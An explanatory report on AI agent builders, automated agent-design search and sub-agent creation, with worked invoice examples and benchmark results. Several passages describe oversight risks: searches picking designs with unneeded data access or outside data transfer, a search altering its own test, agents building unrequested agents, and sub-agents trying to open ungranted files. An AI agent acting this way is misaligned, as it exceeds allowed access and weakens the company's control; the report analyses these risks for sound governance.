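OpenAI introduced Workspace Agents on 22 April 2026 and now offers them on its ChatGPT plans for businesses and educational institutions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), a user describes a job or supplies a file, and ChatGPT helps define the steps, connect tools, add skills and test the agent.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes how to build an agent this way. The user enters a description, reviews a draft plan, makes any changes and selects "Build this agent". An editor then opens, where the user can refine the agent and preview it on a sample prompt before selecting "Create". A user who starts from a template chooses the agent's tools first, then refines it in the same editor. The head of accounts may notice from the draft plan, before the agent is built, that the description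 didn't mention duplicate bills.

Similar sentences typed into this builder can have different effects. If the head of accounts asks for a guardrail such as "never email suppliers", the builder adds it to the agent's instructions, which the model may not follow. If the user instead describes an action constraint for the email app, the builder turns the description into a rule for the user to review. The rule limits what the agent can ask the app to do, for example by allowing messages only to the company's own domain. It does not filter what the app returns, so the agent could still read an email it was not meant to see.

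By default, an agent asks for approval during a run before it changes anything in a connected app. For some apps, the agent's creator can switch this to "Never ask". The creator also chooses whether the agent is private, open to anyone in the organisation who has the link, or listed in the company's directory.

Publishing to the directory requires a permission that administrators attach to a role. Publishing an agent that uses its own shared account, rather than the account of whoever runs it, requires another permission. Once the head of accounts has the right role, the procedure OpenAI describes does not have a second person approve each agent. Colleagues with editing rights can also publish new versions.

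OpenAI leaves any further approval to the customer. Its *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) recommends that administrators set expectations for review, approval and rollback before a broad rollout of agents that can write to outside systems. Administrators can inspect every agent's configuration and remove an agent from the directory, and creators can restore an earlier version. These controls help after a bad launch, but a company that wants someone to approve the invoice agent beforehand has to arrange that itself, perhaps by letting only a few reviewers publish.

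OpenAI has since released a narrower builder in beta. Eligible online businesses in the US can use it to create an agent that answers customers' questions in ChatGPT, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT*. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Business Agent* reports one user's remark that setup is easy because the builder draws many of its recommendations from the company's website. Another user asked the pet retailer Chewy's agent for dog toys, and it replied that it had no live product catalogue connected. The site's writer could not reproduce this single anecdote, but it illustrates a risk for any builder that works from documents, which can describe a business well without giving the agent access to its data.

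### Talkdesk and Emergence AI

Two other companies describe builders that both draft and test agents, but they give people different roles. Talkdesk, which sells customer service software, announced a product in June 2026 that is also called Agent Builder. According to Talkdesk (2026), it turns a company's procedures and policies into instructions and limits for an agent. It checks the instructions for gaps and ambiguities, suggests improvements and also runs the agent on simulated data. When an agent performs badly, the builder diagnoses the problem, recommends a fix and helps to test the agent again. The highest-scoring version goes live after a person approves it.

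Flagging gaps in the instructions directly addresses the problem of the builder making guesses. A builder creating an invoice agent could point out that the instructions do not cover credit notes, and the head of accounts could decide how to handle them. Selecting the highest-scoring version is also a small step towards searching agent designs automatically.

The orchestrator that Emergence AI described in April 2025 starts with a task instead of a request for an agent. It identifies the abilities the task requires, reuses existing agents where they fit and creates new ones where they do not. It then combines the agents into a team and tests it on data or test cases. Emergence AI's *Towards Autonomous Agents and Recursive Intelligence* gives an example from a semiconductor company, where the task was to find the chips with the lowest yield in a production lot. No existing agent could do this,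 so the orchestrator broke the work into steps and wrote an agent for each one.

It also created agents for work nobody had requested yet. It generated questions related to the first one, such as how yield varied across a wafer or between lots, and built agents to answer them. If the invoice job worked the same way, a request to compare invoices with orders might also produce agents that track suppliers' price rises or late deliveries. Some would save time later, but each would be based on a guess about what the company will want next and could need access to data that the original task did not.

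At Talkdesk, a person approves an agent before it goes live. But Emergence AI says that people can inspect and correct its agents at any time and remain involved "at key checkpoints", while automated tests do much of the checking. As the number of agents grows, being able to intervene becomes less useful unless somebody has time to do it. Emergence AI also lists "system sprawl" as a risk, because agents that create agents can overwhelm a company's computing systems.

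Both descriptions are the companies' own accounts. Talkdesk says its builder cuts weeks of work to hours, but its announcement gives no test results. Emergence AI reports that in its own tests with representative business data, the share of tasks passing its checks rose with each successive round. But it says the system reliably produced useful agents only for simpler jobs, such as loading and analysing data, and that harder steps were still being researched. Youtu-Agent's results come from different software and from that project's own team, so they cannot confirm or refute either company's claims, but they are a good reason for an approver to ask for test results as well as the finished definition.

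### Automating packaging and launch with AI2Agent

Some agents depend on programs that someone must first install and configure. Developers usually list the required software and settings in configuration files, and an automated pipeline builds, tests and launches the program. If two pieces of software need incompatible versions of a third, the pipeline stops and a person has to resolve the conflict. *AI2Agent* (Chen, Shi et al., 2025) describes a system that tries to fix such problems itself and then packages the program as an agent.

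1. The system loads a written guideline for the project, with steps such as installing certain packages or downloading a model.
2. It carries out a step and checks whether the step worked.
3. If the step failed, the system examines the error logs and searches a store of past cases for a solution. It can also search online.
4. It tries the solution and repeats the search if the step still fails.
5. It saves the problem and the attempted solution for later use, then moves on to the next step.
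6. When all the steps have worked, it packages the program with a standard interface, so that other software can use it as an agent.

Suppose the company wants its invoice agent to read scanned paper bills, and finds a free program that can. The installation fails because the program needs an older version of an image library. AI2Agent could look up the error, install the older version and continue. When a subsidiary later installs the same program, the solution is already in the store. The published algorithm doesn't limit the number of attempts, so a company using it would want to add a limit, as developers do for an agent's main loop.

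Chen and colleagues tested AI2Agent on 30 AI projects, including programs that generate speech, create images from text and edit images. They also gave people with deep-learning experience the written guidelines and asked them to install the programs by hand. Compared with manual installation, AI2Agent cut the average time for installation and configuration by 78 per cent. This excludes the time for downloading models, which depends on network speed.

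The AI2Agent paper also reports that the success rate rose by 48 per cent, which could mean a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If people succeeded half the time, the first would bring the rate to 74 per cent and the second to 98. The definition of success is also a problem, because a deployment counted as successful if it needed no "additional troubleshooting", and troubleshooting is built into AI2Agent. If the system's own repairs did not count as additional troubleshooting but a person's did, the comparison favoured the system.

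All 30 installations ran locally in a sandbox. Chen and colleagues use "deployment" to mean installing a program and getting it to run, so their success rate doesn't cover the decision to allow a launch.

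## Searching automatically for better agent designs

Talkdesk's builder selects the highest-scoring version of an agent from several attempts. A design search selects from more candidates, often dozens.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) divides the problem into three parts. The search space is the set of agents that the search can produce. The evaluation function scores each candidate. The search algorithm chooses which candidate to try next. For the invoice agent, the search space might be every agent that uses the same four tools, with any prompt and any order of steps. The score might be the share of 200 old invoices on which a candidate reports exactly the errors the clerks know about. The algorithm might show a model the best designs so far and ask for a better one.

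A search can find only the agent designs that its search space includes. Promptbreeder, an earlier system, rewrites an agent's prompts but not its sequence of steps, so it could not add a separate step to check an invoice's totals.

### Recombining modules or writing code

One way to define the space is to fix a set of modules and let the search combine them. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) gives AgentSquare as an example. With three modules for reading an invoice, four for comparing it with the order and five for checking the result, there are 60 possible invoice agents. The company could test all 60, and its security team could review the 12 modules before the search starts. But if a good invoice agent needs a step that none of the modules provides, the search will never find it.

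The alternative is to have a model write each candidate as a program. Hu and colleagues prefer this because a general programming language can in theory express any agent, and because models are already good at writing code. But nobody can list or review the candidates in advance.

Search methods that can change more of an agent do not reliably produce better agents. *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four earlier search methods on five sets of multi-step tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website. The two methods that could rewrite all of an agent's code averaged 40.0 and 62.6 out of 100. A method limited to predefined components averaged 53.9, and one that edited only a written guidance document averaged 20.4.

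### Meta Agent Search

In Hu and colleagues' method, Meta Agent Search, a meta-agent writes each candidate agent in Python, using a framework of under 100 lines that handles basic jobs such as sending a prompt to a model.

1. Archive. The search starts with a collection of up to seven hand-designed agents and their scores.
2. Proposal. The meta-agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code for it. Its prompt asks for designs that are "interestingly new" as well as high-scoring.
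3. Self-review. The meta-agent reviews its own proposal twice. It first compares the design with the archive, looks for mistakes and suggests improvements. It then checks the code again against a list of common errors.
4. Evaluation. The candidate answers a set of validation questions, and the software records its score.
5. Repair. If the code crashes, the meta-agent reads the error message and revises the program, up to five times.
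6. Return to the archive. The candidate joins the archive with its score, and the next round starts from the larger collection.

One design the search produced for science questions has four "experts" answer separately. Three critics from other fields then review each answer, the experts revise, and a final step picks one answer. This takes 21 model calls per question. The code fixes the order of the calls, so by Anthropic's distinction the design is a workflow rather than an agent. Hu and colleagues tested their method only on questions with a single answer, not on tasks that require acting on outside systems.

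The search ran for 25 rounds on ARC, a set of logic puzzles, and for 30 on each of four other tests. GPT-4o designed the agents, which ran on the much weaker GPT-3.5 to save money. The table compares the best results on questions that the search had not used.

| Test | Best hand-designed agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Maths in several languages (MGSM) | 39.0 | 53.4 |
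| Questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.6 | 34.6 |
| Logic puzzles (ARC) | 8.0 | 13.7 |

The gains in reading and maths are well outside the margins of error, but on the other three tests the margins overlap. Hu and colleagues suggest that a better design can catch reasoning errors but cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

Some designs also worked in new settings. An agent the search found on one maths test scored 69.5 per cent on another, against 43.6 for the best hand-designed agent. An agent it found for ARC with GPT-3.5 scored 48.3 per cent when run on a newer Claude model, against 39.3 for the best hand-designed agent. A company may therefore be able to keep a design when it changes models, though it would need to repeat the tests.

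### Precautions with generated code

A code search runs newly written programs before anyone approves them. Hu and colleagues thought their models were very unlikely to write overtly malicious code, but noted that flawed code could still do damage. They ran all generated code in isolated containers, inspected it by hand for harmful behaviour, and added warnings to the software they released.

A person can read 30 short programs, but not the thousands that a longer search might produce, so a company would have to rely more on the container. For the invoice search, the container would hold copies of old invoices and no live credentials, and its only network access would be to the model.

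Hu and colleagues argue that searching in code makes agents easier to audit because people can read the result. El and colleagues warn that such systems are difficult to audit or control inside an automated design loop. Both can be true, because an auditor can read the winning program, but only after the loop has run all the others.

### Whether earlier designs help the meta-agent

Meta Agent Search is based on the assumption that the meta-agent learns from its archive. Hu and colleagues support this with one ARC search, in which the best agent combined ideas that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12. But their maths results hint otherwise, because the best agent scored 67.5 per cent instead of 53.4 when the search started with an empty archive. An empty start gave lower scores on the other three tests they tried.

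El and colleagues tested the assumption using the same four question sets, the same two types of model and 30 rounds per search. They changed only what they showed the meta-agent before each proposal. One version showed it every earlier design, as in Meta Agent Search. Another showed it only the seven starting agents. An "evolutionary" version showed it the seven highest-scoring designs so far. The table gives scores on new questions, averaged over three searches.

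| Test | Best starting agent | Saw all designs | Saw starting agents only | Saw top seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The meta-agent did worse when it saw all its earlier work than when it saw only the starting agents. Most of the difference comes from the maths test. On the other three tests, the averages for the three versions are within about 1.5 points of one another, which is weak evidence of a difference with only three searches each. El and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary version learns best. It scored slightly higher on the questions used during the search, 60.3 to 60.0, but on new questions it scored slightly lower than the version that saw only the starting agents.

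Jiang and colleagues found a larger effect on multi-step tasks. Their system keeps a running list of recurring failures, the fixes it has tried for each, and the results. When they replaced this list with a raw archive of designs, scores and logs, the average score across three sets of tasks fell from 88.8 to 52.7. In a crafting game, the agents kept failing because they wrote "get quartz" where the game required "get 1 quartz". The designer with the raw archive repeatedly rewrote prompts and command rules without finding the error.

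The two studies suggest that a record of attempts helps only if something extracts the lessons from it. In the invoice search, a note that "nine candidates misread credit notes, and adding an example fixed it" would probably help more than the code of all nine.

### How varied the designs are

A search produces dozens of designs, and a company normally keeps one. It could keep several if they had different strengths, perhaps one for scanned invoices and another for long ones, and use a program to send each invoice to the right agent.

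El and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing which questions each agent answered correctly. The agents tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Agents designed from the top seven were more alike than those designed from the starting agents alone, so the evolutionary version produced less variety. This measure makes good agents look similar because they share so many correct answers, but a second measure showed much the same pattern.

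Another of their figures seems to suggest the opposite, but it matters only if the company can tell in advance which agent to trust. For 94 to 96 per cent of the questions on average, at least one of the 90 agents from three searches gave the right answer, while the best single agents averaged about 60 per cent or less. Two of the four tests are also multiple choice, and if 90 agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on nearly every question.

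### When a search pays for itself

A search has a fixed cost, which the new agent's savings have to cover. Hu and colleagues report about $300 in model fees for one of their question-answering searches and $500 for ARC, mostly for testing the candidates. If a $300 search produced an agent that saved a hypothetical two cents per invoice, it would pay for itself after 300 ÷ 0.02 = 15,000 invoices.

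The agents that El and colleagues' searches produced cost more per question than the starting agents, as expected from a design that needs 21 model calls. The search that was given all earlier designs produced the agents that were most expensive to run. The search itself also cost more with each round, because the meta-agent had more to read. A new agent that costs more per task can save money only by being right more often, so El and colleagues compared the cost per correct answer.

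In the same comparison for the invoice agent, again with invented running costs, the present agent costs 6 cents per invoice and handles 75 per cent correctly, which is 8 cents per correct result. The new one costs 6.4 cents and handles 90 per cent correctly. At 8 cents each, 0.9 correct results would have cost 7.2 cents, so the new agent saves 0.8 cents per invoice. A $300 search pays for itself after 300 ÷ 0.008 = 37,500 invoices. A company that gets 2,000 invoices a month would need more than a year and a half to recover the $300, and might well have changed models by then.

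El and colleagues put the break-even point at about 15,000 questions for DROP and MMLU, but only when the meta-agent saw the starting agents and no others. On the other two tests, and with both other versions of the search, the improvement never justified the cost, however many questions the agent answered.

This method counts a wrong answer only as the money wasted on producing it. It suits tasks where a program can check answers cheaply and try again, as El and colleagues acknowledge. But a wrongly handled invoice costs more than the model call. If each error takes $2 of a clerk's time to correct, the present agent costs 56 cents per invoice in total and the new one 26.4 cents, so the search pays for itself after about 1,000 invoices. However, someone also has to collect and label the test invoices, which may easily cost more than $300.

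### MetaAgent-X and the frozen executor

Meta Agent Search changes the agent designs but not the model that carries them out. In *MetaAgent-X* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that this creates a "frozen-executor ceiling". A designer can tell the executor to check its work, but if the executor is bad at checking, no design will fix that. Some earlier systems trained the designer but hit the same limit because they left the executor unchanged.

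MetaAgent-X trains both roles, which a single small model plays under different prompts. Training changes the model itself. The model first imitates successful examples from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and then learns by trial and error.

1. For each maths or programming question, the designer writes four designs as short Python scripts.
2. The executor runs each design four times, which gives 16 attempts at the question.
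3. Each attempt earns a reward for a correct answer and a smaller one for following the required format.
4. The system judges a design by its average over four runs, compared with the other three designs. A design that works three times out of four does well against designs that work once.
5. The system judges the executor by comparing each attempt with all the attempts at the same question.
6. Training alternates between the roles, with 30 steps for the executor and then 30 for the designer.

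Running each design several times helps to separate a bad plan from bad luck in carrying it out. Training the two roles in turn keeps training stable. When Zhang and colleagues trained both at once, the model improved quickly and then collapsed into repeating meaningless text.

They tested models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, on three maths and three programming benchmarks. The larger model's average rose from 27.2 per cent when it answered alone to 38.3 per cent, and the smaller one's from 21.4 to 34.2. The paper's headline gain of up to 21.7 points matches the larger model's improvement on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition. A rival system, MaAS, which trains only the part that selects the design, scored higher on that test, 45.8 per cent against 40.0, but had a lower average.

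Part of the gain comes from training itself. Zhang and colleagues also trained the same models to answer alone, without any designer, and those averaged 29.1 and 29.0 per cent. MetaAgent-X scored higher than these by about 9 points on the larger model and 5 on the smaller.

Their comparison of training schedules gives the best evidence about the ceiling.

| What they trained | Maths | Programming |
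|---|---|---|
| Designer only | 38.6 | 27.5 |
| Executor only | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| Both, in alternation | 44.8 | 32.0 |

Training only the designer did worst of the three, which is consistent with the argument. But in programming, training only the executor came within 1.3 points of training both, so better designs contributed little there. The designer also learned to keep its designs simple, and on the programming benchmark APPS it used only one agent for more than half the problems.

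It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a large model, since a stronger executor may have a higher ceiling or none that matters in practice. A company that rents its model from a provider often cannot retrain it this way. MetaAgent-X also writes a new design for every question, so a reviewer has no fixed design to approve. The company would instead have to approve the designer and the limits on what it may produce.

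### Confirming and conflicting results from 2026

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, reach the most sceptical conclusion. They tested six automatic design methods, including Meta Agent Search but not MetaAgent-X, with models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For comparison, they had the same model answer each question five times and took the most common answer. This vote usually matched or beat the automatic designs, some of which cost up to ten times as much. The clear exception was a set of very hard maths problems, where automatic designs helped the two strongest models.

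They also found that seven of the 14 final designs from one method, AFlow, just ran a single prompt three times and combined the answers, so those searches had only reproduced the vote.

To check whether the tasks were to blame, Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote a new set of financial problems that divide naturally into parts. GPT-5 with the simple vote solved 57.0 per cent. The largest significant gain from an automatic method was 6 points, at nearly twice the cost. The researchers also designed a system by hand that used ordinary code to pass each part to a specialised agent. It solved 96.5 per cent at about the same cost as the vote. However, the researchers had written the problems themselves, so they knew exactly what structure would suit them, much as a company that knows its invoices well would know how to structure a system for processing them.

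*Unified-MAS* (2026) likewise reports that manual systems built for a particular task beat automatic ones in nearly all settings. Giving the automatic systems building blocks generated for the relevant field improved their results and lowered their costs. Meta Agent Search also did poorly in MetaAgent-X, averaging 20.4 per cent on the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 27.2 per cent for the model answering alone. That comparison puts Meta Agent Search at a disadvantage, because for the maths benchmarks Zhang and colleagues reused an agent that Hu and colleagues had found for an easier test with a different model.

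Jiang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence in favour of automatic design. Their system averaged 78.4 on the five sets of multi-step tasks, against 52.2 for a hand-designed agent, but that agent was general-purpose rather than built by an expert for each task. On the customer service tasks, which are the closest of the five to checking invoices, the system's lead was smaller, at 81.3 to 75.0. All the scores on those tasks are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that there were 32 test cases and that the system led by two of them.

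Researchers also disagree about the cause of the weak results. *MAS²*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, attributes them to a "generate-once-and-deploy" pattern, in which a system cannot change its design after it starts work. If this is right, the remedy is to let agents revise themselves while running, which would make it even harder to approve their designs beforehand.

On this evidence, a search can beat a general-purpose agent, particularly on multi-step tasks where the same fixable mistake recurs. It is much less likely to beat a design by someone who understands the task. Before paying for a search, the company should test a simple vote and a hand-built workflow on the same invoices.

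### What the score leaves out

Even the measured accuracy of a winning design is likely to be too high, because the search picks the highest scorer from many candidates and some of them will have been lucky. In El and colleagues' evolutionary version, the best agents for MMLU averaged 76.6 per cent on the questions used for the search and 65.8 per cent on new ones. The company should therefore keep some invoices out of the search and use them only for the final test. It must also prevent the search from changing the test. Jiang and colleagues do this by keeping the evaluator separate from the workspace where their system edits agents.

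Even a fair score would measure only some of what matters. Suppose one candidate opens the order that an invoice cites and gets 94 of 100 test invoices right. Another reads the supplier's entire correspondence, including bank details, and gets 95. The search will select the second, because the score doesn't penalize reading the extra data. It would also select a design that sends each invoice to an outside website for better text recognition, if the test environment allowed that and the score went up. The score also treats missing a €4 overcharge the same as missing a €40,000 duplicate, unless someone weights the errors.

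Later candidates can also inherit unneeded access from the designs they build on.

Hu and colleagues say they optimised only for performance, and leave cost, speed and robustness to future work. MetaAgent-X rewards only correct answers and proper formatting. *MaMa* (2026) says the safety of automatically designed systems remains largely unexplored. It proposes a search that scores each design on how well it does its task and how well it withstands the most harmful attacks another model can find. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports both how useful the agent is and how often attacks succeed, on 100 tasks not used in the search. Such scores are better than accuracy alone, but they reflect only the attacks and tasks tested.

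A company can subtract a penalty from a design's score for each extra permission. But if the penalty is half a point and the extra access raises accuracy by one point, the search will still select the design with the extra access. A firm limit works better for anything the company would never accept. For example, the company can leave the payment tool and outside addresses out of the search space, so the search can't select them however much they would improve accuracy.

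To check the permissions that the search space does allow, the company can remove one tool at a time from the winning design and rerun the tests. If the score stays the same without a tool, the agent probably does not need it. The test invoices have to include rare cases, because a tool that matters only for credit notes will look useless if the tests contain no credit notes.

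## Agents that create other agents while they work

A running agent can also design new agents. These sub-agents start work immediately, often on live systems, whereas a design search ends before the company decides whether to deploy the winning design.

Suppose an invoice agent has 400 invoices to process and each takes 30 seconds. Working alone, it would need 3 hours and 20 minutes. Eight sub-agents working at the same time, with 50 invoices each, would need about 25 minutes. If a person took five minutes to review each sub-agent's instructions and tools, the reviews would take 40 minutes. Unless the software makes the sub-agents wait for approval, they will finish before the person could check them all.

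### Reasons for creating sub-agents

Speed is the most obvious reason, but splitting a task eight ways rarely makes it eight times faster. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, give a formula for the gain:

speedup = total time of all the pieces ÷ (time of the longest piece + overhead)

Four ten-second pieces run in parallel with one second of overhead finish 40 ÷ 11 = 3.6 times faster than they would one after another. In real tasks the pieces differ in length, and the researchers observed speedups of 1.4 to 2.8 times. The invoice job would finish only when the batch with the most awkward invoices was done.

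Sub-agents also keep prompts short. By the 300th invoice, a single agent's prompt would contain the 299 earlier invoices and their orders. Models tend to perform worse as irrelevant material builds up in the prompt, a problem researchers call context rot. A sub-agent starts with a short prompt and returns only its findings.

Some tasks need abilities that the main agent lacks. If its model reads only text, it can pass scanned invoices to a sub-agent whose model reads images.

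Sub-agents can also run on a cheaper model. In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched their system's sub-agents from Gemini 3 Flash to DeepSeek-V3.2. The average cost per question fell from 79 cents to 14 cents, and accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 68 per cent.

### AOrchestra's two operations

Many earlier systems either give each sub-agent a fresh context but no special abilities, or offer a fixed set of specialists that people designed beforehand. AOrchestra instead creates a sub-agent to suit each subtask by filling in four fields. The instruction and context specify what to do and what is already known, while the tools and model determine what the sub-agent can do.

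The main agent, called the orchestrator, has only two operations. Delegate creates a sub-agent, and Finish ends the task with an answer. The orchestrator cannot search the web or run a command itself.

1. The orchestrator reads the task and a summary of any earlier attempts.
2. It calls Delegate with an instruction, context, tools and a model.
3. The software starts a sub-agent on that model and restricts it to those tools.
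4. The sub-agent works for up to 50 steps, then returns a summary of its results, any files it produced and any error messages.
5. The orchestrator delegates again or calls Finish. It has ten attempts at most.

One test question asked how many of the twelve Chinese zodiac figures in a 2015 museum exhibition have a visible hand. The orchestrator guessed the figures' catalogue numbers. The first sub-agent found that these belonged to unrelated works, so the orchestrator told the second not to use them. The fifth ran out of time but had noticed that the snake's hands were inside its sleeves, and the orchestrator included this in the sixth sub-agent's context. The system gave the correct answer, 11, on the tenth attempt, for a total of $3.06. Nobody could have approved the later instructions in advance, because they depended on what the earlier sub-agents found.

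Ruan and colleagues tested AOrchestra on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching the web and working with files. They also used 70 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 100 software bugs from SWE-Bench Verified. The table shows the percentage of tasks each system completed on the first try. All systems used Gemini 3 Flash.

| System | GAIA | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
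| ReAct, a simple single agent | 49.1 | 28.6 | 64.0 |
| OpenHands | 66.1 | 31.4 | 48.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 58.2 | 34.3 | 56.0 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 32.9 | 22.0 |
| AOrchestra | 80.0 | 52.9 | 82.0 |

AOrchestra averaged 71.6, and the next best averaged 49.5. That is a gain of 22 points, or 45 per cent, but the figure in the paper's abstract is 16.28 per cent.

The lead was much smaller when the sub-agents ran on other models. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and with Claude Haiku 4.5, AOrchestra beat the best rival on Terminal-Bench by one task out of 70. With DeepSeek, it lost to mini-SWE-agent on SWE-Bench, 76 to 84. The orchestrator still ran on Gemini in these tests, so AOrchestra also had the help of a second model.

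AOrchestra also cost about eleven times as much per question on GAIA as the simple agent, which complicates the comparison. When the simple agent had three tries at each question, it gave at least one right answer for 66 per cent of questions. That is still well below AOrchestra's 80 per cent, but eleven tries would have been a fairer comparison.

The results also provide little evidence on whether tailored sub-agents beat predefined ones. Claude Code was the only rival that could use predefined sub-agents, and it scored so far below the simple agent on SWE-Bench (22 per cent against 64) that the setup probably did not suit it. A test that used the same worker software with and without the orchestrator provides better evidence for the orchestrator. On Terminal-Bench, adding the orchestrator raised the score from 28.6 to 48.6 with one type of worker and from 34.3 to 44.3 with another.

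### The test of curated context

In AOrchestra, the orchestrator selects the context that each sub-agent receives. To test whether this helps, Ruan and colleagues ran 50 GAIA questions in three ways, giving the sub-agents no context beyond their instruction, the orchestrator's full context, or only the context it selected.

The paper reports 86, 84 and 96 per cent, but its separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions add up to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers out of 50, which is 84, 84 and 92 per cent. By that count, selected context led by four questions. This is weak evidence for the explanation that too little context leaves out useful clues and too much is distracting.

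None of the paper's tests isolates the choice of tools. In the prompts for Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, the format for Delegate has no field for tools, so the orchestrator chose only the instruction, the context and the model. The paper's stated objective is to maximise success minus a penalty for cost, with no penalty for giving a sub-agent more access than it needs.

### EffGen's creation algorithm

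EffGen is an open-source framework for agents that run on small language models. It decides whether to create sub-agents before it starts a task, by giving the request a complexity score from 0 to 10:

score = 0.15 × length + 0.25 × requirements + 0.20 × subject areas + 0.20 × tools + 0.20 × reasoning

EffGen rates each factor out of ten, largely by counting words. For example, it rates the requirements factor by counting question marks, semicolons, list items and the word "and". By default, EffGen splits any task that scores at least 7.

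Suppose the request is "Check these 400 invoices against their purchase orders and report any mismatches." It scores 2 for length because it has 12 words, and 2 for requirements because it has one "and". Even with the highest ratings on the other three factors, the total is 0.3 + 0.5 + 2 + 2 + 1.8 = 6.6, so one agent would check all 400 invoices. The score depends on how complicated the request sounds, not on the number of invoices. The company could change a setting so that EffGen always creates sub-agents.

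EffGen can use a model to split a task into subtasks and label each with a specialisation, such as "research", "data" or "analysis". Srivastava and colleagues give an algorithm that then runs once for each subtask.

1. Model: copy the parent's.
2. Depth: add one to the parent's depth, which counts the levels of agents above the new one.
3. Parent: record the parent's identifier.
4. Identifier: generate a new one.
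5. Tools: if the setting `inherit_tools` is on, copy all the parent's tools. If it is off, select tools for the specialisation.
6. Memory: share the parent's memory or create an empty one, depending on another setting.
7. System prompt: generate one for the specialisation.
8. Steps: allow half as many as the parent may take.
9. Time: divide the parent's time limit by the number of subtasks.

In EffGen, a sub-agent always uses its parent's model and may also inherit its parent's tools and memory. EffGen generates a new identifier and system prompt for the sub-agent, and gives it tighter limits on steps and time than its parent has. The sub-agent can still use all of its parent's tools by default, because `inherit_tools` is on unless changed.

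Turning the setting off would help, but a sub-agent's tools would then depend on a broad label that a model chose. An invoice sub-agent labelled "data" might get a general set of data tools when it needs only three specific ones. The paper defines a sub-agent's tools as a subset of its parent's, but the published algorithm does not check this.

The paper is also inconsistent about the limits. Its default settings give each sub-agent half the parent's time, however many subtasks there are. With a ten-minute limit and five subtasks, each sub-agent would get five minutes under those settings but two under the algorithm. The default maximum depth is 3 in the settings and 2 in a diagram. The current code also keeps a record for each sub-agent instead of building a fully independent agent, so a company would have to test which limits its installation applies.

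### How well models grant access

In AOrchestra, a model can choose a sub-agent's tools. *CLAWARENA-TEAM* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models make such choices. It tested 12 models as main agents on 258 tasks across 41 scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and business.

Each scenario has documents, images, recordings and other files. The main agent can read only text and can open only some of the folders, so it has to use sub-agents. For each sub-agent, it writes a system prompt and chooses a model, tools and accessible file paths. Every main agent chooses from the same sub-agent models, so differences in the scores come from the main agent. Automatic checks score the results, without a model as judge.

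The benchmark measures the share of tasks completed and four aspects of how the main agent manages its sub-agents. Tool precision is the share of granted tool types that a sub-agent used, and path precision is the share of granted files that it opened. The other two are whether a sub-agent with a read-only job received a tool that can change files, and whether the main agent chose a suitable model for images or sound. The overall score is the completion rate multiplied by the average of the four management measures. For Claude Fable 5, that is 74.4 × 0.806 = 60.0.

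| Main agent | Tasks completed (%) | Tool precision (%) | Path precision (%) | Overall score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4 | 76.4 | 49.2 | 60.0 | $92.80 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8 | 69.8 | 45.7 | 53.8 | $23.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6 | 79.9 | 47.5 | 51.0 | $43.30 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.3 | 67.4 | 44.4 | 50.4 | $22.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 77.3 | 40.8 | 49.7 | $19.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.5 | 76.4 | 36.6 | 49.6 | $20.50 |
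| Kimi K2.6 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 41.9 | 49.0 | $28.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.6 | 77.3 | 43.2 | 48.5 | $39.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9 | 73.9 | 46.3 | 46.4 | $1.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 60.9 | 72.5 | 40.7 | 46.4 | $15.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.6 | 79.0 | 37.9 | 43.9 | $3.50 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 34.5 | 22.4 | 11.7 | 15.3 | $0.80 |

All the models except GLM-4.7-Flash scored at least 92 per cent on both measures that the table leaves out. They rarely gave an editing tool to a sub-agent that only had to read, and they usually sent images to a model that could process them. But no model reached 50 per cent on path precision, so the typical sub-agent could open at least twice as many files as it used.

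A sub-agent may need access to files it never opens, because it may not know which one contains the order it is searching for. The measure also treats all files alike, so access to an unneeded payroll file counts the same as access to an unneeded manual. But Xiong and colleagues found no sign that the extra access helped the sub-agents complete more tasks.

Sub-agents also tried to open files they had not been granted access to, about 0.5 times per sub-agent under GPT-5.5, 5.8 under DeepSeek V4 Pro and 11.4 under GLM-4.7-Flash. This can happen because the sub-agent strayed from its task or because the main agent had not granted a file the sub-agent needed. The software refused access in both cases, so the limit did not depend on any model complying with it.

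Over the whole benchmark, the main agents each started between 168 and 683 sub-agent runs or programmed workflows. Most were new runs in the foreground, and some models hardly used background runs, although parallel work is a main reason to have sub-agents. When a new file corrected an earlier one, a main agent sometimes acknowledged the correction but left the old answer in its finished document. An invoice agent could make the same mistake if a purchase order changed while its sub-agents were working.

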